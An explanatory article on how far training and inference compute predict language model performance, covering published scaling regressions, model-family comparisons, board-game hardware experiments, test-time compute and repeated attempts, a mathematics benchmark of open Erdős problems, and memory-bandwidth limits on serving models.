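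An outsider who knows only the developer's hardware starts with a much larger error. Even a good outside estimate of training compute can be wrong by a factor of three. In the middle of the invented S-curve above, an error of that size moves the predicted score by 13 points either way, and a factor of ten moves it by 24. The outsider would also need to know where the developer's curve lies, which depends on the developer's data and methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that work on a model after pretraining can shift its scores substantially without changing its pretraining compute.

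Developers rarely publish the information an outsider would need to forecast a model's performance from its training compute. OpenAI described a successful forecast of this kind in its GPT-4 report but withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, so nobody outside the company could have made the forecast or can repeat it now.

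## How much training computation explains across published models

Unlike a developer, who can hold its method fixed, an outsider usually has to compare models built with different data and methods. Across 809 language models released between late 2022 and March 2025, training compute explains about a third of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test with ten answer choices per question instead of four. Yet it explains an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the gap between the best models at the start and end of that period. Both figures come from the same regression, a formula that researchers fitted to all the models to separate several influences on their scores.

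### The regression

Most of the data come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran the same tests on thousands of models that anyone can download. The researchers looked up how much text each developer had used and combined it with the number of parameters to get training compute. They then fitted this formula:

ln(S ÷ (1 − S)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + date effect + developer effect + model effect

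S is the share of questions the model gets right, adjusted for guessing, and C is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a right answer, which equals 0 at a score of 50 percent and turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. Release dates are divided into three periods, and all models from the same period have the same date effect. All models from the same company have the same developer effect. The model effect is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

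Ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2 (e^0.789). A model that scores 50 percent has odds of 1 to 1. With ten times the compute, its odds would be 2.2 to 1, which is a score of 69 percent (2.2 ÷ 3.2). The same increase lifts a score of 10 percent to 20 percent and a score of 90 percent to 95 percent. The slope is quite uncertain. Its standard error is 0.192, which gives a 95 percent interval of 60 to 76 percent for the new score of the model that started at 50 percent.

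Compute, date and developer together explain 53 percent of the variation in log-odds. Because the three overlap, the researchers used a Shapley decomposition, which adds them to the formula in every possible order and averages how much each improves the fit. Compute accounts for about a third of the total variation, and date and developer together account for about a fifth. The remaining 47 percent is unexplained variation between individual models.

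Even models from the same company vary widely in how well they perform for a given amount of training compute. Among the main developers, a model at the 90th percentile does as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times as much compute. That difference is enough to raise a score from 50 percent to 78 percent.

This spread limits what compute can reveal about any two models. The table applies the regression's slope to two models from the same developer and period, and assumes that the model effects follow a bell curve:

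| Difference in training compute | Expected score of the larger model if the smaller scores 50% | Chance that the model with more compute scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 56% | 63% |
| 3-fold | 59% | 70% |
| 10-fold | 69% | 87% |
| 100-fold | 83% | 99% |

Some of the unexplained variation comes from how the researchers built the dataset. Of the 809 models, 770 are versions of only 211 base models, which other people often trained further. The researchers usually assigned each version the compute of its base model, so compute can't explain differences between those versions. Errors in the compute estimates also add to the unexplained variation and tend to make the slope look flatter than it is.

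A developer effect of d on the log-odds is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(d ÷ 0.789). Nvidia has the largest effect, 1.412, so its models score as if they had 61 times the compute of a small developer's models. OpenAI's effect of 0.805 is equivalent to about 10 times the compute, but its standard error is 0.692, so the true advantage could be zero. Every OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI model in the data has more compute than the median for the major developers, so the regression can hardly separate these companies' skill from their scale.

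### Why compute's share is larger at the frontier

The frontier figure comes from comparing the top-scoring models of different periods. Meta's Llama 2 70B led at the start with an adjusted score of 30.2 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led at the end with 84.6 percent. The researchers put their training compute at 10^23.9 and 10^27.6 FLOP, a 5,000-fold difference, and divided the rise in log-odds among the terms of the formula:

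| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Date | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

(The parts add up to 2.6 because of rounding.) In this comparison, compute explains more than the whole rise, and the negative model effect offsets the excess. The model effect is negative because GPT-4.5 did worse, relative to Llama 2, than the formula predicts from its compute, date and maker.

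The one-third figure measures how much compute helps predict the score of any model in the data, and most of these models differ in compute by far less than 5,000-fold. The frontier figure measures how much of one very large gap in scores compute accounts for. The 5,000-fold difference in compute across that gap corresponds to 2.9 on the log-odds scale, while the 41-fold spread within developers corresponds to only 1.3.

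The frontier share is less certain than the range of 80 to 90 percent suggests. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size or how much text it was trained on, so the researchers used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI. The resulting figure of 4×10^27 FLOP is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knows of. If the true figure were a tenth as large and the slope stayed the same, compute would explain about 84 percent of the rise instead of more than 100 percent.

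The researchers repeated the analysis without that website's estimates. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, at 73.2 percent, and compute contributed 1.5 to the rise in log-odds. Their table lists the total rise as 2.5, apparently by mistake, since the two scores imply a rise of 1.8. Using 1.8, compute would explain about four fifths of the rise.

The slope also seems flatter for large models. When the researchers split 122 models from major developers at the median compute, the slope was 1.096 in the lower half and 0.467 in the upper half. If the upper slope is applied to the gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, compute explains about two thirds of the rise. Compute was probably the largest cause of progress at the frontier for this kind of model, but the estimate of 80 to 90 percent assumes the same slope across the whole range.

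### Models with nearly the same compute

Epoch AI has measured how scores on two harder tests vary with training compute. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions with four answer choices, and most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP score about as well as guessing. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute goes with a gain of about 12 percentage points. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems, the gain is about 17 points, but the scores are more scattered.

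Some pairs of models in the same data depart a long way from these trends:

| Test | Model and its training compute | Score | Rival and its training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4 (June 2023), 2.1×10^25 | 33% | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 1.3×10^24 | 43% |
| GPQA Diamond | DBRX, 2.6×10^24 | 30% | DeepSeek-V2, 1.0×10^24 | 42% |
| MATH Level 5 | Llama 3-70B, 7.9×10^24 | 22% | Llama 3.1-70B, 7.9×10^24 | 39% |
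| MATH Level 5 | Llama 3-70B, 7.9×10^24 | 22% | Qwen2.5-72B, 7.8×10^24 | 58% |

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4 with a sixteenth of the training compute. Meta released Llama 3.1-70B three months after Llama 3-70B, and Epoch AI lists the same compute for both. The newer model scores 17 points higher in mathematics. On the trend, a gain that size takes ten times the compute. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scores 36 points higher than Llama 3-70B, which would take about 130 times the compute on the same trend.

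These pairs are extreme cases, and scores on GPQA Diamond have a standard error of 2 to 4 points for most of these models. Even so, no one could have predicted the 36-point gap in mathematics from compute figures.

### Differences between model families

Companies often release families of models that differ in size but are trained in much the same way. Some families gain more than others from additional compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families. A single weighted average of the eight scores accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation between models, so it works as a rough measure of general ability.

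Within each family, this measure rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The slope varied more than fourfold between families:

| Family | Gain in general ability per tenfold compute |
|---|---|
| OPT (Meta) | 0.13 |
| Pythia | 0.17 |
| StarCoder (for programming) | 0.19 |
| Falcon | 0.29 |
| Llama (Meta) | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 0.52 |
| CodeLlama (Meta, for programming) | 0.58 |

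A straight line fits well partly because many families have only three to five sizes. The slopes differ partly because the families cover different parts of the S-curve. OPT and Pythia include much smaller models than Llama 2 does, and small models sit on the flat lower part of the curve. Some of the difference in slope would therefore appear even if all the developers were equally skilled.

Ruan and colleagues also compared compute with other test scores as a way to predict a model's performance. They fitted curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones on four tasks that other researchers had described as emergent. For two of the tasks, the weaker group was every model trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, which took 8.4×10^22 FLOP. For the two arithmetic tasks, they set the limit at a quarter of that. The typical errors below are the square roots of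 the average squared errors they report:

| Task | Error when predicting from compute | Error when predicting from other test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

Other test scores predicted results better than training compute on every task because they already reflect the developer's data and methods. They also worked for models whose compute is secret. On AgentBench, which tests models as agents on a variety of tasks, Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict the results of GPT-4 and Claude 2 with a typical error of about 1.5 points. But no one can test a model before it is built, so a forecaster may have only the planned compute for a future model.

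### The best score attainable with a given amount of compute

A developer planning a training run might care less about the average result than about what a good team could achieve with the same budget. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates this upper limit from about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones. For each test, the paper fits an S-curve that 98 percent of models should fall on or below:

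limit = y₀ + L ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is the logarithm of the compute used to pretrain the base model, and y₀, L, a and b are constants for each test. The scores are for models after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a usable product. Using the 98th percentile instead of the highest score makes the curve less sensitive to a single lucky or suspicious result.

At 10^24 FLOP, the fitted limits are:

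| Test | Attainable score |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% |
| BBH (varied hard language tasks) | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in many subjects) | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 54% |
| MUSR (reasoning over long stories) | 54% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 42% |

At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s could do 10^24 operations in about seven hours. A company with that much hardware could therefore expect these scores from less than a day's training if it also had a competitive method and enough chip memory and data.

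The paper tests its curves by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. The error for a range of compute is zero if 98 percent of the new models in that range fall on or below the curve. The average error was 2.2 percentage points for the S-curve and 3.6 for a flat line, which does not vary with compute.

This comparison overstates how much compute helps to locate the upper limit, because the measure penalizes curves too little for being too high. A curve set at a score of 100 percent would have every model on or below it and an error of only 2 points, but it would be useless as a forecast. The paper's other measure, pinball loss, counts how far each score lies from the curve. On that measure the S-curve did 21 percent better than the flat line, so compute still helps to locate the limit.

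The limit stayed fairly stable over time for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR. It kept rising in mathematics, where newer models exceeded the old curve more often than expected. In a separate fit in the paper, based on parameter count instead of compute, the attainable mathematics score for a 13-billion-parameter model rises from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end. The attainable MMLU-Pro score rises from 15 to 52 percent.

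Better methods don't explain all of that rise, because recent small models train on much more text. Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, for example, while Meta used 2 trillion for Llama 2, so two models of the same size can differ about 18-fold in training compute. The curve of mathematics scores against compute rose mainly at the largest budgets, with little general improvement at small ones.

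The best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute than the scores of base models, which developers have pretrained but not yet refined. Base models with more compute sometimes scored lower than base models with less. The best scores are more consistent partly because of selection, since they come from the strongest of many refined versions, while each base model is a single version. Base models were already close to the best post-trained scores on MMLU-Pro but far below them in mathematics and in following instructions, so post-training matters much more for those two.

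*Prescriptive Scaling* also looks for abilities that underlie scores on the six tests. Three such abilities capture about 95 percent of the variation in scores, but only the first clearly rises with compute. A forecaster could not infer the other two from a model's compute figure.

### A common scale for capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model that now produces the Epoch Capabilities Index:

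score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (A − D)))

A is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. If α is 2, a model half a unit above that level scores 73 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used no information about compute or release dates, so any relationship between ability and compute comes from the scores.

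On this scale the first GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. (The published index uses larger numbers for the same kind of measure.) Ho and colleagues also related ability to METR's time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69A − 4.58)

The relationship between ability and time horizon was fitted to about 60 percent of the models with both measures, and the rest were kept to check it. Ability explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62 percent. The formula gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5.

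A single ability score does not capture some differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models do better than their scores predict on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several of them do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding images.

To find the effect of compute alone, Ho and colleagues compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation used a single training recipe. Ability rose by 0.41 for each tenfold increase in compute in the first generation, 0.46 in Llama 2 and 0.28 in Llama 3.1. The researchers could not explain the low figure for Llama 3.1. The average is 0.39, so by the time-horizon formula, a model trained with ten times the compute can complete tasks about four times as long.

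These slopes can also be used to estimate compute's share of progress at the frontier for a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Grok 4 has an ability of 2.51, which is 0.91 more than GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 24 times as much compute. At the average slope, the additional compute corresponds to an increase of 0.53, or 59 percent of the gain. The lowest and highest slopes give 42 and 70 percent. Compute still explains a large part of the progress, but clearly less than the 80 to 90 percent found for MMLU-Pro. However, this estimate applies slopes from Llama models to a much larger model of another kind.

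### Compute and release date rise together

Developers tend to adopt better methods and larger budgets at the same time. Ho and colleagues say this makes it hard to attribute gains to either one, so they measured slopes within model families that each used a single training recipe.

Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter models show how large the resulting error can be. Between Qwen1.5, in February 2024, and Qwen2.5, in September, the training text grew from 3 trillion to 18 trillion tokens, so compute rose sixfold. The score on MATH Level 5 rose from 19 to 58 percent. On Epoch AI's trend, a sixfold increase in compute corresponds to about 13 points, a third of the actual gain. A line drawn through these two models would attribute 50 points to every tenfold increase in compute, three times the trend. The trend may also be too steep, since it too combines older models with newer ones.

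The 809-model regression uses date effects to separate progress in method from the effect of compute. It estimates general progress over the whole study period at 0.692 on the log-odds scale, equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute. However, models released several months apart can share a date period, so the regression could still attribute some progress in method to compute. To check this, the researchers replaced the date periods with quarters, and then with a smooth monthly trend. The shares of variation hardly changed. They also found no significant change in the slope from one period to the next.

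The range of model release dates also affects correlations between tests. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that the figure depends heavily on which models it includes. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings may correlate less with those from other tests.

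### Computation missing from the count

Multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens and by 6 counts only the computation used to train that model on text. It leaves out the computation that went into any larger model that helped to train it. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the teacher, which may have taken far more computation to train.

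The regression's main example of improved efficiency omits most of the compute behind the newer model. The researchers compared the smallest models that scored at least 15 percent on MMLU-Pro. Google's Flan-UL2 took 10^23.1 FLOP to train, and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B was counted at only 10^21.4, about a fiftieth as much. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a trained 15-billion-parameter model and training the result to imitate the original on 94 billion tokens. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens had taken about 7×10^23 FLOP, or 300 times the amount counted for Minitron. With that included, Minitron took more compute than Flan-UL2. Counting such models this way may explain part of Nvidia's 61-fold advantage over small developers.

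Epoch AI notes the same difficulty with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was distilled from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its training implicitly includes the larger model's compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimates for this reason, but the regression on 809 models did not exclude them.

The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, which took more GPU-days than pretraining for Reflection's Beam. The regression excluded 10 reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because its data did not cover the compute such models use while answering. Including them did not change the shares of variation explained across all models. At the frontier, compute then explained less of the progress, though it was still the largest influence.

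### Leaked test questions

A model can score well on a test because its training text included the questions. This adds variation in scores unrelated to compute, and it could also exaggerate the effect of compute if large models memorise leaked answers more easily than small ones do. Ruan and colleagues say their method doesn't account for this leakage.

One model in the data for *Prescriptive Scaling* has suspiciously high scores. It is a version of Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 that its maker named "Benchmaxx", and it scored 83 percent on BBH and 48 percent on MATH Level 5. The next-best model built on the same base scored 36 and 8 percent. The paper does not establish the cause, but it notes that other developers usually reproduce a genuine improvement, while an isolated jump may come from test data leaking into training or from tuning a model to the test.

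The paper also checked for leakage more broadly, using the AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. If its questions had leaked into later training data, models released afterwards should do better on it than their scores on an older mathematics test predict. Among 90 models with similar scores on the older test, the later ones did slightly better than expected, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.15). A large effect from leakage of the AIME 2025 is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. The check also could not detect leakage of the older test's questions, which were public before any of the models came out.

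### Models released since March 2025

The regression's data end in March 2025, when the Open LLM Leaderboard closed, and include almost no reasoning models, which have led the field since. These models were already scoring above the older trend by then. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 81 percent on MATH Level 5 in Epoch AI's tests, compared with 45 percent for Llama 3.1-405B, but it has no public compute estimate, so the 17-point slope does not include it. MMLU-Pro also has little room left for higher scores, since GPT-4.5 had already reached an adjusted score of 85 percent.

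*Prescriptive Scaling* tested about 2,400 newer models that anyone can download and that were missing from the leaderboard, released from April 2024 to March 2026. Curves fitted to the older leaderboard models still marked the upper limit on most tests. The main exception was again mathematics, where the newer models outperformed older ones trained with the same compute.

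## What more hardware adds when a system is running

Training compute doesn't include the computation a system uses while it runs. The effect of that computation is easiest to measure in board games, because a researcher can run the same program on different machines and have the versions play each other. In these tests, more hardware makes the program stronger, but each doubling usually helps less than the one before, and a better program on a small machine can beat the old one on a very large machine.

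### Chess programs and search depth

Players' strength is usually expressed as an Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, then

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76 percent of the available points, and a lead of 400 to about 91 percent.

In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs, who had built the chess machine Belle, made versions of it play each other. They differed only in how many plies they looked ahead (a ply is one move by one side):

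| Search depth (plies) | Rating | Gain from the last ply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,235 | — |
| 5 | 1,570 | 335 |
| 6 | 1,826 | 256 |
| 7 | 2,031 | 205 |
| 8 | 2,208 | 177 |
| 9 | 2,328 | 120 |

A good search method must examine roughly six times as many positions for each additional ply, which takes about 2.6 doublings of speed. On that basis, the gain per doubling fell from about 130 points to 46. An earlier experiment by Thompson, covering three to eight plies, showed no such decline and averaged about 250 points per ply, so the results from Belle alone did not make it certain that gains shrink. Games between versions of one program also tend to exaggerate differences in strength.

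IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), who built it, report that it had 480 special-purpose chess chips, each able to examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together the chips could examine about a billion positions a second at peak, but the machine averaged 126 million during the match, about an eighth of its peak. A year earlier, a version with 216 chips had lost to Kasparov. Between the matches, the team more than doubled the number of chips but also redesigned them to recognise more features of a position, so we can't tell from the two results how much the additional speed contributed.

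Deep Blue's supercomputer ranking did not reflect its strength at chess, because the ranking used the Linpack benchmark, which ran only on the machine's ordinary processors and not on its chess chips. In June 1997 it ranked 259th, with a Linpack speed of 11.38 billion FLOP/s. An RTX 5090 gaming card has a peak 64-bit speed about 140 times as high.

### AlphaGo on one GPU and on 280

Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, provides a more direct test of hardware. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) ran it on one to 280 GPUs with two seconds per move. The last column below shows the rating gain per doubling of GPUs since the previous row.

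| GPUs | CPUs | Rating | Gain per doubling of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 | — |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 | 557 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 | 112 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 | 16 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 | 176 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 | 94 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 | 42 |

A second GPU made AlphaGo strong enough to beat the one-GPU setup in about 96 percent of games. At the bottom of the table, a doubling added 42 points, which gives a 56 percent chance of winning. The decline is uneven because the first four rows come from a version running on one machine and the last four from a version spread over many. With 64 GPUs, the multi-machine version used fewer search threads than the single machine, which may explain why going from 8 to 64 GPUs added so little. Within each version, every step added less per doubling than the one before.

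The following year, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, which ran on one machine with four of Google's TPU accelerators. In their tests, at five seconds per move, it had a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,144 for the original AlphaGo on 176 GPUs. At 42 points per doubling, the older program would have needed 49 more doublings of its hardware to close that gap, which is more hardware than anyone could build. AlphaGo Zero's neural network reached 3,055 when it chose each move from a single pass through the network, without searching ahead, which is close to the original AlphaGo's rating with search on 176 GPUs.

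AlphaGo Zero gained this strength by playing 29 million games against itself over 40 days, which moved much of the computation from play to training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in the board game Hex. A program trained with ten times as much computation could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the computation during play. A forecaster who looked only at the hardware a program runs on would miss this advantage from training.

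### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A language model can use more computation on a question by reasoning for longer, answering many times, or dividing the work among several copies of itself. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested longer reasoning. Whenever the model was about to stop, the software added "Wait" and made it continue. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, rose from 50 to 57 percent, a gain of two questions, and then levelled off.

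Longer reasoning can also make models less accurate. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which this happened, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. The extra computation gave the models more opportunity to be distracted.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

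chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 40 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 99 percent chance in 100. But the problems in a test differ in difficulty. Suppose the model has a 50 percent chance per attempt on half of them, a 5 percent chance on a quarter and no chance on the rest. It solves 26 percent of the test with one attempt per problem, 60 percent with ten and 75 percent with 100. More attempts can't raise the score above 75 percent, because the model has no chance on the remaining quarter.

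Generating more answers helps only if there is also a way to recognise the correct one. A computer can check a program against tests or verify a formal proof. Without such a check, developers often take the most common answer, which works only if the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. If a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time but gives the same wrong answer 45 percent of the time, generating more answers makes the wrong one more likely to be chosen.

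Some published results show how much repeated attempts improve accuracy. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 models gives scores for R1-Zero, a reasoning model, with one answer per question and with a vote among 64 answers. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, its visual puzzle test, at two levels of effort. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave a model up to 250 attempts at fixing software bugs.

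| Model and test | Score with less computation | Score with more computation | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, AIME 2024 | 71.0% (one answer) | 86.7% (most common of 64) | 2.6 |
| o3 preview, ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% (6 answers) | 87.5% (1,024 answers) | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (one attempt) | 56% (any of 250 succeeds) | 5.0 |

The programming result has the largest gain partly because the starting score was the lowest and partly because a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests. A user without those tests would have to find a good repair among 250 attempts.

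Another way to use more hardware is to run several copies of a model at once, which can divide the work or compare results. xAI reported in July 2025 that Grok 4 scored 37.5 percent on the proof problems of that year's United States Mathematical Olympiad, and that Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel, scored 61.9 percent. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers did 90 percent better than a single agent on the company's own research tasks. The group used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. Both companies were reporting on their own products, and neither comparison gave a single agent the same total computation as the group, so the results don't show that a group uses hardware better than a single agent given more computation would.

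### Two open problems for $300 each

Most tests of this kind use questions with known answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a harder test, with 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had resolved by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Paul Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures for their importance and difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can check a proof. It got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

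A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. The other four models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved no problems.

Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varying software. Across all attempts it solved five of the 68, at a total cost of over $220,000:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
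|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The cost of each new solution rose steeply. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom put the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, which is what 68 attempts at $300 would cost. But they explain that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so their software charged its tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, about half the true ones. Attempts that reached the limit actually cost $545 to $572 each, so the whole run cost about $37,000. With that larger budget Astra also solved problem 1, for $405, though Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it towards the score. Counting that solution, the first pass solved three problems at about $12,000 each. The remaining attempts cost over $180,000 and solved two more, at more than $90,000 each.

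Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000 by dividing $300 by the 3 percent success rate. That is a fair average for a first pass over the list, but it would badly underestimate the cost of solving one more problem once the easiest have been solved. The later attempts varied in software as well as budget, so they were not a controlled test of budget size.

Astra's successes were concentrated in a few problems. It succeeded in 14 of its 20 completed attempts at the five problems in the table and in none of its 172 attempts at 56 others. If every problem had offered the same chance per attempt, Astra would probably have solved about 13 of the 61 at least once. Astra may still be able to solve some of the 56, because a model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails three times in a row about 30 percent of the time.

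The choice of model mattered more here than the budget. Astra solved problem 74 every time, for as little as $47, while the other four models failed to solve it with $300. GPT-5.6 Sol could write roughly twice as many tokens as Astra for the same money.

Some of the money went to writing the proofs in Lean. An OpenAI model's earlier solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model could therefore find a correct argument but run out of budget before formalising it.

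Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from any source by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from a set of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. A forecaster would need to know how much computation those proofs took, including the failed attempts, to tell how much of the progress came from a better model and how much from more hardware. AI companies had disclosed little about the computation or failed attempts behind their earlier mathematical results.

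### How memory limits the speed of an answer

Long reasoning is useful only if the machine can produce it in a reasonable time. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters from memory. When it serves a single user, this sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The RTX 5090 can read 1.79 TB a second from its 32 GB of memory, so with a 14 GB model (7 billion parameters at 16 bits) it can produce at most 1,790 ÷ 14 ≈ 128 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 1.8 trillion operations a second, less than 1 percent of the card's 16-bit peak. An H100 has a much higher peak, but its limit on the same model is 239 tokens a second, only 1.9 times the RTX 5090's.

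| Model | Size in memory | Read per token | Limit set by an RTX 5090's bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 16 bits | 14 GB | 14 GB | 128 tokens/s |
| 7 billion parameters, 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 3.5 GB | 511 tokens/s |
| 32 billion parameters, 4 bits | 16 GB | 16 GB | 112 tokens/s |
| 70 billion parameters, 4 bits | 35 GB | 35 GB | does not fit (51 tokens/s if it did) |
| Beam (501 billion, 23 billion per token), 4 bits | 251 GB | 11.7 GB | does not fit (153 tokens/s if it did) |

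Storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 makes a model four times as fast, usually with some loss of accuracy. Reflection's Beam reads only a small part of its parameters for each token, so it would run faster than the 32-billion-parameter model if it fit on the card, but storing it would take eight such cards.

A model that is slightly too large for a card can still run if some of its parameters are kept in the computer's ordinary memory. Suppose the card holds 30 GB of the 70-billion-parameter model and the remaining 5 GB is in memory that the processor reads at 90 GB a second. Each token then takes 17 milliseconds for the part on the card and 56 for the rest, so the maximum speed falls from 51 tokens a second to 14, even though only a seventh of the model is off the card. A 20,000-token chain of reasoning would take at least 24 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the 32-billion-parameter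 model that fits.

These limits assume that the chip reads the parameters once for each token it generates. Developers can exceed them with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Without it, real speeds are lower than the limits because the chip also has to read what it has stored about the conversation.

### Many users at once

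A data centre can spread the cost of reading the parameters over many users. If 100 people are waiting for their next token, the chip reads each parameter once and uses it 100 times. With 16-bit parameters this raises the work from about one operation per byte to about 100, and by the roofline rule an H100 needs about 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy. The limit for the whole group is

total tokens per second ≤ users × bandwidth ÷ (size of parameters + users × size of cache)

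The cache holds intermediate results for the earlier tokens in each conversation so the model does not have to recalculate them. Users can share the parameters, but each conversation has its own cache. In Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the cache takes up about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits, or 33 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens, which is more than the memory on an RTX 5090.

The next table applies the formula to this model on a server with eight H100s, which has 640 GB of memory and can read 26.8 TB a second. The figures exclude the time the chips take to communicate with each other and to process new input.

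| Users at once | Length of each conversation | Memory used | Limit per user | Limit for the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 tokens | 141 GB | 190 tokens/s | 190 tokens/s |
| 100 | 2,000 tokens | 206 GB | 130 tokens/s | 13,000 tokens/s |
| 500 | 2,000 tokens | 468 GB | 57 tokens/s | 28,700 tokens/s |
| 15 | 100,000 tokens | 632 GB | 42 tokens/s | 640 tokens/s |

Every row uses the same chips, with the same peak FLOP/s. With short conversations, going from one user to 500 multiplies the server's output by 150, although each user waits about three times as long for an answer. With long conversations, the server has enough memory for only 15 users, and its output is 1/45 of what it is with 500 users having short conversations.

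Agents have long conversations like these because they keep adding code, search results and tool output. The *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* by SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, uses 393 recorded coding sessions. The median request contained 142,016 input tokens and produced only 444 output tokens. Most of the input repeats earlier requests, so the machine can reuse its cached data if it still has room for it. If it doesn't, operators have to move the data into slower memory or onto disks, according to SemiAnalysis.

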